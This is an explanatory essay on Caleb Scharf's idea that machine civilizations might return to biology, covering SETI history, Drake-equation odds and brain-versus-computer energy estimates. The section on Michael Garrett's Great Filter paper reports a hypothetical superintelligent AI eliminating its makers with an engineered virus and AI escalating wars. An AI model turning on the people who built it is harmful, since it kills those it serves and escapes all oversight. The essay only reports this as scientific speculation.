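# Caleb Scharf's essay "Where do minds belong?" and the idea that machine intelligence may return to biology

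## Before 2016: the case that aliens would be machines

The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf published *Where do minds belong?*, an essay on intelligent life in the universe, in the online magazine Aeon on 22 March 2016. At the time, he directed the astrobiology center at Columbia University; he is now senior scientist for astrobiology at NASA's Ames Research Center. By 2016, several astronomers had argued that any aliens humanity meets will most likely be machines. Scharf takes that view seriously, then suggests that machine minds might have reasons to return to living bodies.

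The idea of machine aliens draws partly on predictions about computers on Earth. Futurists expect a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and the future becomes unforeseeable. The mathematician and computer scientist Vernor Vinge coined the term and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it, according to Charbonneau's *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (2024). If a singularity happens on Earth, one may have happened elsewhere long ago, which would bear on the older puzzle of why we have detected no signals from aliens.

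### The silence and the search

In 1950, at lunch with colleagues at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, meaning aliens. His question grew into the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life could have arisen in many places, yet we see no sign of it. The Milky Way has roughly a trillion planets. Many of its stars are far older than the Sun, and one ambitious civilization could spread across the galaxy in a few million years. The astrophysicist Michael Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler concluded from this that nobody else is out there.

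The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, looks for evidence of aliens, mostly in radio or optical signals. It began in 1960, when the American astronomer Frank Drake pointed an 85-foot radio dish in West Virginia at two Sun-like stars and found nothing. Radio searches look for signals confined to a very narrow band of frequencies, since natural sources such as pulsars emit across a wide range. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, thinks the silence so far proves little. Writing for Caltech's alumni, he points out that searchers have examined only a few thousand star systems over a wide range of frequencies. Even their best instruments would miss a distant transmitter broadcasting in all directions unless its power were about 10,000 times humanity's total energy use.

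In 1961 Drake presented a formula for the number N of civilizations in the galaxy that might be detectable:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp the share of them with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each system. The factors fl, fi and fc are the chances that life, then intelligence, then technology appears on such a planet. L is the number of years a technological civilization lasts. Because N is proportional to L and nobody knows L, SETI researchers began asking quite early how civilizations end.

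Artificial intelligence then entered the discussion. As Charbonneau notes, the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky warned in 1965 that creating artificial intelligent beings might be a fatal crisis for a young civilization, which would be a reason for L to be short. A year later, he and the American astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that such beings could improve themselves and would probably live much longer than people do, which would be a reason for L to be very long.

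The first US–Soviet conference on SETI, which the two countries' academies of sciences sponsored in Soviet Armenia in 1971, also included an afternoon on AI. Forty or fifty people attended the six-day meeting, and Sagan told a Boston audience the next year that it had made the subject respectable (transcript in *Life Beyond Earth and the Mind of Man*, ed. Berendzen 1973). In a separate paper, *Possible Forms of Intelligence* (1971), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy asked what AI research could teach about interstellar communication. He thought people might add artificial powers to their own minds bit by bit, until their intelligence lay "mainly in the artifact and only slightly in the original carcass". His scenario involves no takeover and no moment when anyone decides to become a machine.

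### Why machines would follow

Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy and former NASA chief historian, gave the argument its most systematic form in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). A postbiological civilization is one whose minds run mainly on machines and no longer on living tissue. Dick calls the universe postbiological if most of its intelligent life has made this change.

Dick begins by estimating how old alien intelligence could be. The universe is 13.7 billion years old, and the oldest Sun-like stars formed within about its first billion years. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, as on Earth, the earliest minds could be some 7.5 billion years old, and the earliest in our own galaxy four or five billion. We don't know whether any civilization lasts that long. Humans are the only known example, and we can conclude from them only that a civilization with radio can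 survive for a century. Dick cites an estimate that an impact large enough to bring down civilization strikes Earth about every 300,000 years. But he thinks a society that learned to deflect such objects, or moved part of itself into space, could last for billions of years.

His argument needs far less time than that, because culture changes much faster than biology. Dick's Intelligence Principle is that keeping, improving and passing on knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be ...". A society able to raise its intelligence, whether by genetic engineering or by AI, will do so or suffer for it. Genetic engineering has to work within the structure of the brain, so Dick expects AI to overtake it. On his rough timetable, a technological civilization is biological for its first 100 years, a mixture of people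 and machines until 1,000 years, and almost certainly postbiological after that. He concludes that only one civilization in a million is still biological, since a technological civilization stays biological for about a thousand years out of a possible billion.

Dick's argument depends mostly on the principle, which he admits rests on extrapolation, since nobody has a working theory of cultural evolution even for Earth. The principle draws its support from natural selection, which requires competition, so a society with no competitors could decline to build its successors without coming to harm. Dick considers moral resistance, citing Francis Fukuyama's case for regulating biotechnology to protect human nature, and replies that such objections may weaken over a thousand years. The reply has some merit, because a ban would have to hold everywhere and permanently, and a single escape by the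 machines would defeat it. But it only makes the transition likely, not inevitable. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* later used the principle as a starting point and ranked AI as a possible seventh great stage in the evolution of life.

Shostak has a simpler argument that aliens would be machines, based on timing. In *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), he reasoned that a species develops synthetic intelligence shortly after it invents the technology for communicating across space, and nobody can hear a civilization before it has radio. Marketplace (2010) quoted him putting the gap at a few hundred years, "at least if we're any example". The gap may be shorter for Earth. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) thought AI could possibly match human abilities before the end of this decade, which would be about 135 years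 after Marconi's first radio transmissions.

Shostak expected machines to improve very quickly after that. In *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010), he said that a machine as capable as one human would have a successor within five years that outthinks all humanity combined. Each new machine could begin with everything its predecessors knew and could be repaired indefinitely. Shostak even thought that the first such machines might come to dominate the galaxy's intelligence in a "winner take all" contest. This last idea is much more speculative than the argument from dates, which does not depend on it.

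In October 2015, five months before Scharf's essay, the cosmologist Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, added physical reasons in the Nautilus article *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of "wet" brains, and human brains may already be near the limit. Rees saw no such limit for silicon, though Scharf later took up the question of how much energy silicon minds would need. Space is also hostile to living bodies, but it may be the best place for machines to build. Journeys beyond the nearest stars take longer than a human lifetime.

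Rees also argued that life on different planets would be unlikely to develop in step. A planet that lags behind Earth would show us no technology, while life around an older star may have had a head start of a billion years. Rees measured the organic phase of a technological civilization in centuries, so we would be very lucky to observe one during that phase. He allowed that beings who cross interstellar space could be organic if they had conquered death or learned to hibernate.

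### What the odds depend on

All three men rely on the same piece of arithmetic. Suppose that a civilization spends 1,000 years as a biological society with radio and then 100 million years as a machine society. Someone who detects it at a random moment is 100,000 times as likely to find it in the long phase as in the short one:

100,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100,000

The odds of 100,000 to 1 assume that every civilization makes the transition to machine intelligence. If only a share p does, the odds fall to p × 100,000 to 1. They still favor machines by 1,000 to 1 if one civilization in a hundred does, but they are even if only one in 100,000 does. If machine minds are impossible, the calculation doesn't apply. So the conclusion can hold even if few civilizations make the transition, as long as the share is well above one in 100,000.

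The evidence for p comes from one planet, where the outcome is not yet known. Charbonneau, a historian of science, argues that SETI researchers have tended to project the worries of their own time onto alien civilizations. At the 1971 conference, the astronomer James Elliot proposed exploding the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals together, far from Earth, as a signal to aliens. More recently, astronomers have planned searches for industrial pollution on distant planets. Expecting to find alien AI fits the pattern. This history is a good reason to distrust one's sense that the transition is obvious, though the idea may still be true.

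De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to account for the uncertainty. He ran the Drake equation at least 100,000 times for each scenario, drawing every factor at random from a wide range, and did this separately for biological civilizations and machines. He treated building an AI as an extra step, as hard as the earlier step to interstellar communication, so in many runs the machine phase never came. The results for the Milky Way were as follows.

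| Median lifetime, biological | Median lifetime, machine | Machines dominate | Biology dominates | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 million years | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| 1 million years | 1 million years | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| 1,000 years | 100 million years | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

The bottom row uses the same lifetimes as the sum above, but the advantage of machines is much smaller. In the median run, the galaxy has 103 machine civilizations and about half a biological one, a ratio of about 220 to 1. The extra hurdle and the enormous variation of lifetimes around their medians both contribute to the difference. The middle row is somewhat doubtful because it depends on De Visscher's assumption that machines would spread much faster. Biological civilizations are about a hundred times as numerous there as machine ones, but machines still come out ahead because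 he uses that assumption to count the galaxy as theirs in every run where they are present at all. Readers who reject the assumption have reason to disregard the row.

There is a more awkward problem. Existing for 100 million years is not the same as being visible for 100 million years, and Garrett works out how far apart the two could be. He lets a civilization's technology grow exponentially at a rate α. We can detect it only between a lower level K_min, where its signals are too weak to reach us, and an upper level K_max, beyond which it uses means we do not know how to look for. The time it spends in between is

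τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min)

where α is ln 2 divided by the time the technology takes to double. Garrett assumes a millionfold improvement between the two levels, whose natural logarithm is about 14. With a doubling time of 100 years, the civilization stays detectable for some 2,000 years. With 25 years it is about 500, and with five years about 100. A machine civilization that doubled its technology every year would be gone from view in about 20.

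If the machines are visible for only those 20 years instead of 100 million, and the biological society is visible for all of its 1,000 years, the odds reverse and a random detection is 50 times as likely to find biology. The exponential growth is a guess, though, and Garrett lists several things that would keep a civilization visible for longer, among them automatic beacons that run for millennia after their builders have moved on. He also recommends searching for the waste heat of very large structures, which does not depend on anyone using radio. The timing argument therefore works much better for machines that leave large, lasting traces than for machines that send messages.

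### Where to look, and for what

These authors gave SETI mostly similar advice. Dick observed that machines can tolerate vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures, so a search for them need not be limited to planets around Sun-like stars, or to planets at all. He thought they might talk among themselves by radio but would have little wish to contact creatures like us, and would be more interested in receiving our signals than in sending their own. If so, SETI would have to eavesdrop on their conversations, which is harder than picking up a signal aimed at Earth.

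Shostak reasoned that machines would need energy and raw material, so he suggested spending some search time on hot stars, black holes and neutron stars. He also proposed Bok globules, dense clouds of gas and dust at around minus 263 °C, because machinery runs more efficiently when it can release its heat somewhere cold. At a later astrobiology conference in Chicago, he guessed that the machines might spend their time simulating their ancestors. Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* reported that he described his presentation as "a very speculative talk".

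Rees disagreed with them about where to search first. He still wanted to start with Earth-like planets orbiting long-lived stars, arguing that we may only ever recognize a small and untypical fraction of the intelligence that exists. He was closer to the others on what a search would find. He doubted that a detected signal would be a message anyone could decode, and thought it more likely to be a by-product, or even a malfunction, of a machine far beyond our understanding. In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, a later Scientific American article written with the astrophysicist Mario Livio, he added that searchers should watch for artefacts inside the solar system and for Dyson spheres, structures built around a star to collect much of its power.

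Even a deliberate transmission might escape notice. Rees pointed out that compression removes whatever is predictable in a signal, so the better it works, the more the result resembles noise. Scharf opens his essay with the same idea, that the machines' messages could be so well optimized and encrypted that we could not tell them from static. The universe would then seem empty only because of our own shortcomings.

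## March 2016: the argument that machine minds might return to biology

Aeon gave Scharf's essay two titles, *Where do minds belong?* and *Intelligent machines might want to become biological again*. According to the subtitle, minds may have been switching between living bodies and machines "for aeons". Scharf starts with the case for machine aliens, much as Dick, Shostak and Rees had made it, then argues that the machines may have an energy problem.

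### From machine aliens to living ones

Scharf first observes that predictions of a singularity and of machine aliens have recently merged. Together, they offer an answer to the Fermi paradox. If technology and biology always end in machine intelligence, the aliens may have changed so much that we wouldn't recognize them.

We could also miss their messages if compression and encryption made them look like static. This is a reasonable explanation for messages between machines, but less so for a beacon, because anyone who wants strangers to notice a signal has a reason to make it stand out.

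It also does not explain why aliens have not come here. Hart's 1975 argument started from what he called Fact A, the absence of aliens on Earth now, which has nothing to do with radio. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank, Scharf and a colleague treat Fact A and the radio silence as separate puzzles in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019). Like Shostak, they consider the silence weak evidence. They find Fact A harder to explain, because by Hart's and Tipler's calculations a single species could send probes across the galaxy in about 650,000 years.

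Scharf then questions whether the machines will win at all. He argues that fashionable accounts of their inevitable triumph contain biases and assumptions that could stop them from coming true. His example is energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but he estimates that a computer of 2016 would need the output of China's Three Gorges Dam to run one uploaded mind (a person's mind copied into a machine).

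This account of the argument's last step relies on a reader's summary, the blog post *Where Will Our Intelligence Take Us, or Take Us Over?* (2016), published the day after the essay. Suppose a machine intelligence absorbs the species that built it and spreads into the galaxy because it can tolerate more environments. Its poor energy efficiency might eventually force it back to biology, perhaps in a more refined form than the original. Living bodies would bring back the old environmental limits, which might make further expansion seem less desirable and even lead the civilization to abandon the great engineering of its machine age. The blogger's "forced" may be stronger than Scharf meant, since in Aeon's heading the machines only "might want to" go back.

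The argument from energy use to biology needs further assumptions. High energy use gives a machine civilization a reason to change only if energy is scarce or more efficient rivals are competing with it. A civilization with a whole star to itself may not need to save energy. Nor would machines need whole bodies to gain the brain's efficiency. They could grow neural tissue in a tank, or copy its methods in another material, and keep using robots for everything else. Scharf's idea is strongest if the efficiency depends on living cells that feed, repair and replace themselves using common materials, because machines trying to match that might end up building organisms.

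### Machine intelligence as a phase

Most people who expected machine aliens thought the change from biology to machines would be permanent. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who classified civilizations by how much energy they use, said in a 1981 interview that humanity might switch to electronic life in a hundred years, and that "electronic life is better". Dick's timetable likewise ends once the machines have taken over. In Scharf's essay, life may adopt machine intelligence for a while, give it up, and perhaps adopt it again.

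The odds of 100,000 to 1 in favor of machines assumed a single machine phase of 100 million years. If minds alternate between biology and machines, the odds depend on how much time they spend in each form. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine phase lasts 10,000 years before its energy demands end it, and that the biological phase afterwards lasts a million. A civilization picked at a random moment is then 100 times as likely to be biological as machine. Nobody knows either duration. The odds of detecting a biological civilization could also be lower, because living beings who have lost interest in expansion could be very hard to find.

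Scharf has leaned toward both views. Jaime Green interviewed him for the book *The Possibility of Life* (2023), which The Daily Beast excerpted as *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?* He wondered whether biological intelligence is "a fleeting thing" and found it more sensible to imagine machine intelligence lasting for millions of years. But he told Green that a machine era was only one path that life could take. His doubt that this era is inevitable fits the essay well, though machines that last for millions of years fit it less well unless they have found a way to get enough energy.

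The Serbian astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2018) proposed a similar reversal in *Post-postbiological evolution?*. He argued that in many scenarios a civilization that has left biology behind will later reintegrate with the living universe, in a wider sense of "living" than today's. He compared this to an expanding Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. By the end, nobody could tell the products of culture from the natural environment, which would make such a civilization difficult to detect.

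### Whether everyone would go back

An explanation of Fact A has to cover nearly every civilization that ever existed. Hart joked that explaining why one species stayed at home would not explain why those of Procyon IV, Sirius II and Altair IV had also failed to come. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), Jason Wright and colleagues gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to the mistake of taking behavior that is plausible for one culture of one species and applying it to all cultures and species throughout the history of the galaxy. Scharf, Wright and their co-authors raise the same objection in the 2019 paper, warning against answers in which all settlements permanently lose interest in nearby stars, since nobody knows what aliens want.

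The difficulty is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that n machine civilizations have arisen and that each, independently, has a chance q of remaining a machine civilization and expanding. The chance that none of them does is

P = (1 − q)^n

If q is 1% and there have been ten civilizations, P is about 0.90 and a return to biology explains Fact A quite well. With 1,000 civilizations, P is about 0.00004, and the tendency to return would have to be about 99.93% reliable to raise it to 0.5. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord make the same point about self-destruction, which would do little to resolve the paradox if it removed only 99% of civilizations. They argue that if we take the scientific uncertainties seriously, it's not at all unlikely that we are alone, in which case there is no absence to explain.

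Switching back and forth between biology and machines makes the problem worse. Ten civilizations that each pass through ten machine phases have a hundred opportunities to expand. If the chance of expanding is 1% in each phase, the chance that none of them ever expands is 0.37, compared with 0.90 if each has only one machine phase.

The best reply is that the formula assumes each civilization's outcome is independent, but energy limits would affect them all. Unlike politics or taste, the physics of computation is the same on every planet, so if it makes machine minds unsustainable, it does so for all 1,000 civilizations. If there is a 30% chance that physics forces every civilization back to biology and that none expands afterwards, there is at least a 30% chance that the galaxy looks empty, however many civilizations there are.

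That reply explains why machines would return to biology, but not why they would then stay at home. Scharf has a fair argument that living beings couldn't travel as far, since he told Green that biology is too vulnerable to interstellar radiation and long travel times. The idea that they would also lose the wish to expand is harder to defend. In *Against the Empire* (2008), Cirkovic argued that becoming postbiological removes most, if not all, biological motives, as part of a case against expansionist civilizations. On that view, machines would be content to stay put, and a return to biology might revive the urge to spread. Former machines could design their new bodies without the old urges, but staying at home would then be a choice again, and 1,000 civilizations need not all make it. They could also send robots, which don't need to carry a mind that uses a lot of energy.

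The requirement is easier to meet, though, for civilizations that have already returned to biology. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argue that the absence of aliens is evidence only against civilizations that expand exponentially. Civilizations that grow slowly or have collapsed could exist now without our knowing. Former machine civilizations could be among them, but this doesn't explain why no civilization seems to be in the phase of fast growth.

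### A galaxy where settlements give up

There is a weaker version of Scharf's proposal that doesn't require every civilization to stay at home. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues model a galaxy in which settlements spread from star to star and eventually die. X is the fraction of settleable systems that have a settlement. T_l is the average time a settlement needs to launch a probe to another settleable system, including any wait for one to drift within range, and T_s is how long a settlement remains able to launch. The fraction changes at the rate

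dX/dt = X(1 − X)/T_l − X/T_s

The part with T_l counts new settlements, which become rarer as empty systems run out, and the part with T_s counts the deaths. When the two balance,

X = 1 − T_l/T_s

Settlements that last 250,000 years and need 200,000 years to launch would occupy a fifth of the available systems. If they die before they can launch, settlement ends.

The model is useful here because its definition of death includes a permanent cultural shift to a society that doesn't settle nearby stars, and a return to biology could qualify. Machine civilizations could then expand for a while, as in the blogger's summary, if the average settlement stopped expanding soon after founding a successor.

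The model allows for an unvisited Earth. If 3% of systems are settleable and settlements last a million years, Earth has about a 10% chance of having gone at least a million years without a visit. In one simulation that ended with a few clusters of worlds that kept resettling each other, the chance was about 89%.

I would not lean too hard on that result, however.

The model gives all settlements the same launch rate and average lifetime, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues note that in a more realistic version the fastest expanders would probably dominate. If a few settlements remained machines and their descendants did too, those descendants could fill the worlds the others had left alone.

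### What the machines would leave behind

In the blogger's version, the machines spread into the galaxy before they return to biology, so some of what they built should still be there. Garrett expects structures such as Dyson spheres to persist for millions of years. He also can't rule out long-lived relic signals, though he thinks we might have detected them by now.

Small relics may be a bigger problem, because they take so few resources to make. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, imagines a civilization that launches one 10-kilogram probe a year for 10,000 years, one for each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. At 1% of the speed of light, a probe carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometer of space near Earth in nine hours. If each successful probe built two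 or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. Ivliev concludes that even one old civilization of this kind within reach of us should have left artefacts nearby, and that there probably was no such civilization. A machine phase of 10,000 years would be long enough to launch the first probes, and the probes could keep spreading after their makers had returned to biology.

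But nobody has searched the solar system well enough to exclude a dormant 10-kilogram object. Robert Freitas made a similar objection in 1985, when he pointed out that the argument from probes works only if they would be here today and we would have noticed them. Ivliev also predicts that successful expansion would be quiet and leave faint traces, so our failure to find any is weaker evidence against it. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues think that a 10,000-year settlement on Earth four billion years ago would almost certainly have left no surviving record.

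These replies work less well for very large structures. A swarm of collectors around a star keeps absorbing light and giving off heat for as long as it holds together, even if no one uses it anymore. Scharf's proposal therefore fits the evidence best if the machine phase is short or modest. But a machine civilization running short of energy would have an obvious reason to build collectors before considering a return to biology.

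### Garrett's alternative: AI ends civilizations early

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, suggests a much grimmer role for AI. It may be a Great Filter, a barrier that stops almost all life from becoming a widespread civilization. Rival groups might build AI into their weapons, and its speed could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A superintelligent AI might also come to see its makers as a nuisance and eliminate them, for instance with an engineered virus.

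Spreading to several planets would give a species some protection, but Garrett expects AI to develop much faster than space travel. He thinks superintelligence is perhaps a few decades away, and a self-sustaining society on several planets many decades or even centuries away. If AI also outpaces space travel for other species, a civilization can communicate for only about 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, a new civilization appears about once a century. The number of communicating civilizations in the galaxy is then N = 0.01 × L, where L is the number of years each can communicate, so there are only one or two at a time.

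Garrett and Scharf disagree most directly about whether biology would be useful to a machine. Garrett doubts that AI would gain anything lasting from merging with living tissue, which needs complicated maintenance, has limited processing power, declines quickly and copes badly with harsh environments. He thinks a superintelligence focused on computational efficiency might resent the energy and space that organisms take up. Scharf also argues from efficiency, but he considers the brain the more efficient computer. Both could be partly right, since a machine might want neurons but have no use for humans.

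Garrett's filter has to be as reliable as Scharf's return to biology. At one new civilization per century, ten million appear in a billion years. If 1% of them escaped the filter and lasted a billion years each, the galaxy would now have about 100,000 civilizations rather than one or two.

Machines are a further difficulty for Garrett's explanation. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that the limit of 100 to 200 years may apply to the biological makers, but the machines that replace them should be active and visible. Garrett himself considers machines especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. A nuclear war might destroy them along with their makers, but an engineered virus would leave them behind as the kind of civilization whose absence he is trying to explain. Scharf's proposal handles this problem better because it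 gives the machines a reason to stop spreading.

In his 2025 paper, Garrett moved away from self-destruction as an explanation and attributed the silence to the short time that civilizations remain detectable. He calls this a "transcendence filter". It is similar to the opening idea of Scharf's essay, that machines could be too advanced for us to recognize. It too explains the silence better than it explains why nobody has come here.

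## 2016 to 2026: whether the energy argument holds

Machines would have a reason to return to biology only if living tissue could think using far less energy than they need. As evidence, Scharf compares the human brain with the computers of 2016. Chips have improved much since then, and AI can now do some of the hardest intellectual work without copying a brain.

### The essay's figures

Scharf compared the brain's 20 watts with the output of the Three Gorges Dam, the world's biggest hydroelectric plant. He also estimated, in a passage quoted in the blog post *A power shortage* (2016), that uploading all 7.3 billion people then alive to machines would take at least 140,000 petawatts (a petawatt is a million gigawatts), or about 800 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere.

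These figures agree with one another. Dividing the total by the number of people gives the power for one mind:

140,000 PW ÷ 7.3 billion ≈ 19 GW

The dam's full capacity is 22.5 gigawatts. Earth intercepts about 174 petawatts of sunlight, which is about an eight-hundredth of the total power needed, as Scharf says. His factor of about a billion is also right, since 19 gigawatts is about a billion times the brain's 20 watts. Computers would have to double their efficiency 30 times to run a mind on a brain's power, because 2^30 is about a billion.

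The most efficient supercomputer of June 2016 performed 6.67 billion calculations per second for each watt, according to TOP500 (2016), a ranking of the world's fastest machines. The best in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) performed 73.28 billion. An 11-fold gain in ten years is one doubling every 2.9 years, and at that rate 30 doublings would take 87 years from 2016, until about 2103. AI chips have improved faster, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and would need about 62 years, until 2078.

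Thirty doublings would have a precedent. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu note in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (2023) that modern chips do about a quadrillion times more computing per unit of energy than ENIAC did in 1946, which is 50 doublings. But they estimate that CMOS, the standard chip technology, can improve only another 50- to 1,000-fold, or six to ten doublings. The gains since 2016 have already cut the essay's 19 gigawatts to about 1.7. A further 1,000-fold improvement, the top of the estimated range, would cut that to 1.7 megawatts, still some 87,000 times what a brain uses. If that estimate and Scharf's starting figure are both right, CMOS chips will never be as efficient as a brain.

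### What the machine has to reproduce

The starting figure is much less certain than the arithmetic. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's power consumption. Sandberg (2016) answered him in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, shortly before Scharf's essay appeared. Electricity Forum's *Only 20 watts needed to power the human brain* quotes Discover magazine's far lower estimate of 10 to 20 megawatts for a processor as smart as a brain.

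| | Krauss | Scharf | Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for one mind | 10 TW | 19 GW | 10–20 MW |
| Power of a brain | 10 W | 20 W | 20 W |
| Gap | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 0.5–1 million |
| Doublings needed | 40 | 30 | 19–20 |
| Years, at 2.9 per doubling | 116 | 87 | 55–58 |

Krauss's figure is more than 500 times Scharf's, although the two men wrote within a year of each other. Sandberg calculated that Krauss's 10 terawatts could power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain, at 25 billionths of a joule per operation, his average for computers then in use. The same calculation for Scharf's 19 gigawatts, using the most efficient supercomputer of 2016, gives about 1.3 × 10^20. Published estimates for the brain run from 10^13 to 10^25. Sandberg objected that choosing one of them and working out the energy it requires "will give you any answer you want".

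Much of the spread comes from how closely the simulation has to follow the biology. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 calculations to simulate one small piece of a cell for a millisecond. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reproduces the neuron's firing without tracking the currents and takes 13. Sandberg assumes 100 billion neurons with about 8,000 synapses, or connections, each. The table below combines his numbers with the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100 chip, which is up to 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

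| What the computer simulates | Operations per second | Power on H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane currents at every synapse | 10^21 | 690 MW |
| Simple model at every synapse | 10^19 | 7.4 MW |
| Simple model, once per neuron | 1.3 × 10^15 | 0.9 kW |

The power required in the top row is over 700,000 times that in the bottom row, on the same chip. The requirement could be even higher. The philosopher Paul Thagard has argued that the brain may have far more computing elements than neurons, and that these elements might even be individual protein molecules.

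All three rows are too low for a real machine, because they include only arithmetic at the chip's top speed. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used Japan's K supercomputer to simulate 1.73 billion simple neurons, about 2% of the number in a human brain. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. Simulating a whole brain in real time would have required about 120,000 such machines, which at 12.7 megawatts each would have drawn about 1.5 terawatts. Better software and purpose-built chips would reduce that enormously, but the K simulation makes 19 gigawatts look like a fair guess for 2016.

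The upper rows matter for uploading a person, because the copy must keep that person's memories and character, and nobody knows how much detail those depend on. Before the simulation starts, someone would also have to scan and map the brain's complete three-dimensional structure, then give the copy simulated senses and a simulated body, as Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* explains. Building a machine that only has to be as clever as a person involves none of this.

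### How close the brain is to the physical limit

Machines could beat the brain by a wide margin only if physics leaves room for it. The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 K, this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

so 20 watts could pay for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. (Sandberg's own value for the limit is less than half the correct one, which matters little in estimates this rough.)

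How close the brain is to the limit depends on what one counts. Sandberg cites a model in which a network of neurons loses about one bit of information each time a neuron fires. With 100 billion neurons firing once a second, the minimum power is 3 × 10^-10 watts. The brain uses almost 70 billion times that, which would leave machines a lot of room to be more efficient.

In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit. He points out that kT ln 2 is enough only for a bit that may come out wrong half the time, or that takes forever to switch. A usable bit needs roughly 5 to 50 times more. The brain is also mostly wiring, and a signal loses energy along the whole wire. Cannell estimates a minimum of about 1 watt for the wiring and between 0.1 and 1 watt for the synapses' arithmetic, compared with the roughly 10 watts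 he thinks the brain has available. Sandberg's tiny figure covers the information that the network loses, whereas Cannell's covers the work of moving signals around and combining them.

Critics objected that physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. Light or superconducting wires could carry signals using less energy, and reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the limit. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and that reversible ones may never be practical at room temperature. That restriction makes sense for forecasting AI in the coming decades, as he was doing, but it is much less helpful to Scharf, whose machines may have had millions of years to solve the engineering.

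Old machines could also move somewhere cold. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so it is 31 times lower at 10 K than in a human head. The dark clouds that Shostak proposed searching are about that cold. A brain that depends on liquid water cannot work at that temperature.

Cannell thinks highly of the brain, but the gap he estimates is far smaller than Scharf's. By his estimate, a graphics chip of 2021 performs about as many operations per second as a brain and uses about 300 watts, 30 times as much as the brain. Memory is the harder problem. The chip holds less than a thousandth of the data required, and reading a brain's worth of connections from memory a few centimeters away, 100 times a second, would take about 300 kilowatts. That is 30,000 times his figure for the brain, but only 1/75,000 of the full capacity of the Three Gorges Dam.

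### Intelligence that does not copy a brain

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling, networking and other equipment. By the essay's count, that is barely enough to run one and a half uploaded minds. The biggest single site in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Anthropic and Amazon run, with about 1.04 gigawatts for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about 5% of the power one uploaded mind would need on 2016 technology, or 60% of what it would need at the efficiency of 2026's best supercomputer.

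Yet AI models running in data centers now prove major theorems without simulating a brain. A model also doesn't need a whole data center to answer one person. According to Epoch AI, a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds. For a 1,000-watt oven, that is 10,000 joules, enough to run a brain for a little over eight minutes. If a person would have taken half an hour to write the answer, the machine used less energy than the writer's brain. This comparison leaves out the energy used to train the model, and a hard proof can take vastly more computing than a single query, but the result is still far from a billionfold disadvantage.

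Sandberg had expected something like this. A computer sorts a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour because human thought handles each item in a slow and roundabout way. An AI designed from scratch could use compact methods for reasoning too. He thought the brain's energy use proved only that a system that efficient can exist, and that other minds might need more energy or less.

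*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) came closer to Scharf's position. It argued that the energy needs of current semiconductor technology are a significant, perhaps insurmountable, barrier to any artificial general intelligence. Its premise was that a machine can match human intelligence only by performing computations of the same complexity at the same rate, and it did not count clever programming as a way around this. That premise is much less plausible now. A defender could say that mathematics is still a limited domain, but it is far broader than maze navigation, the paper's example of a limited domain.

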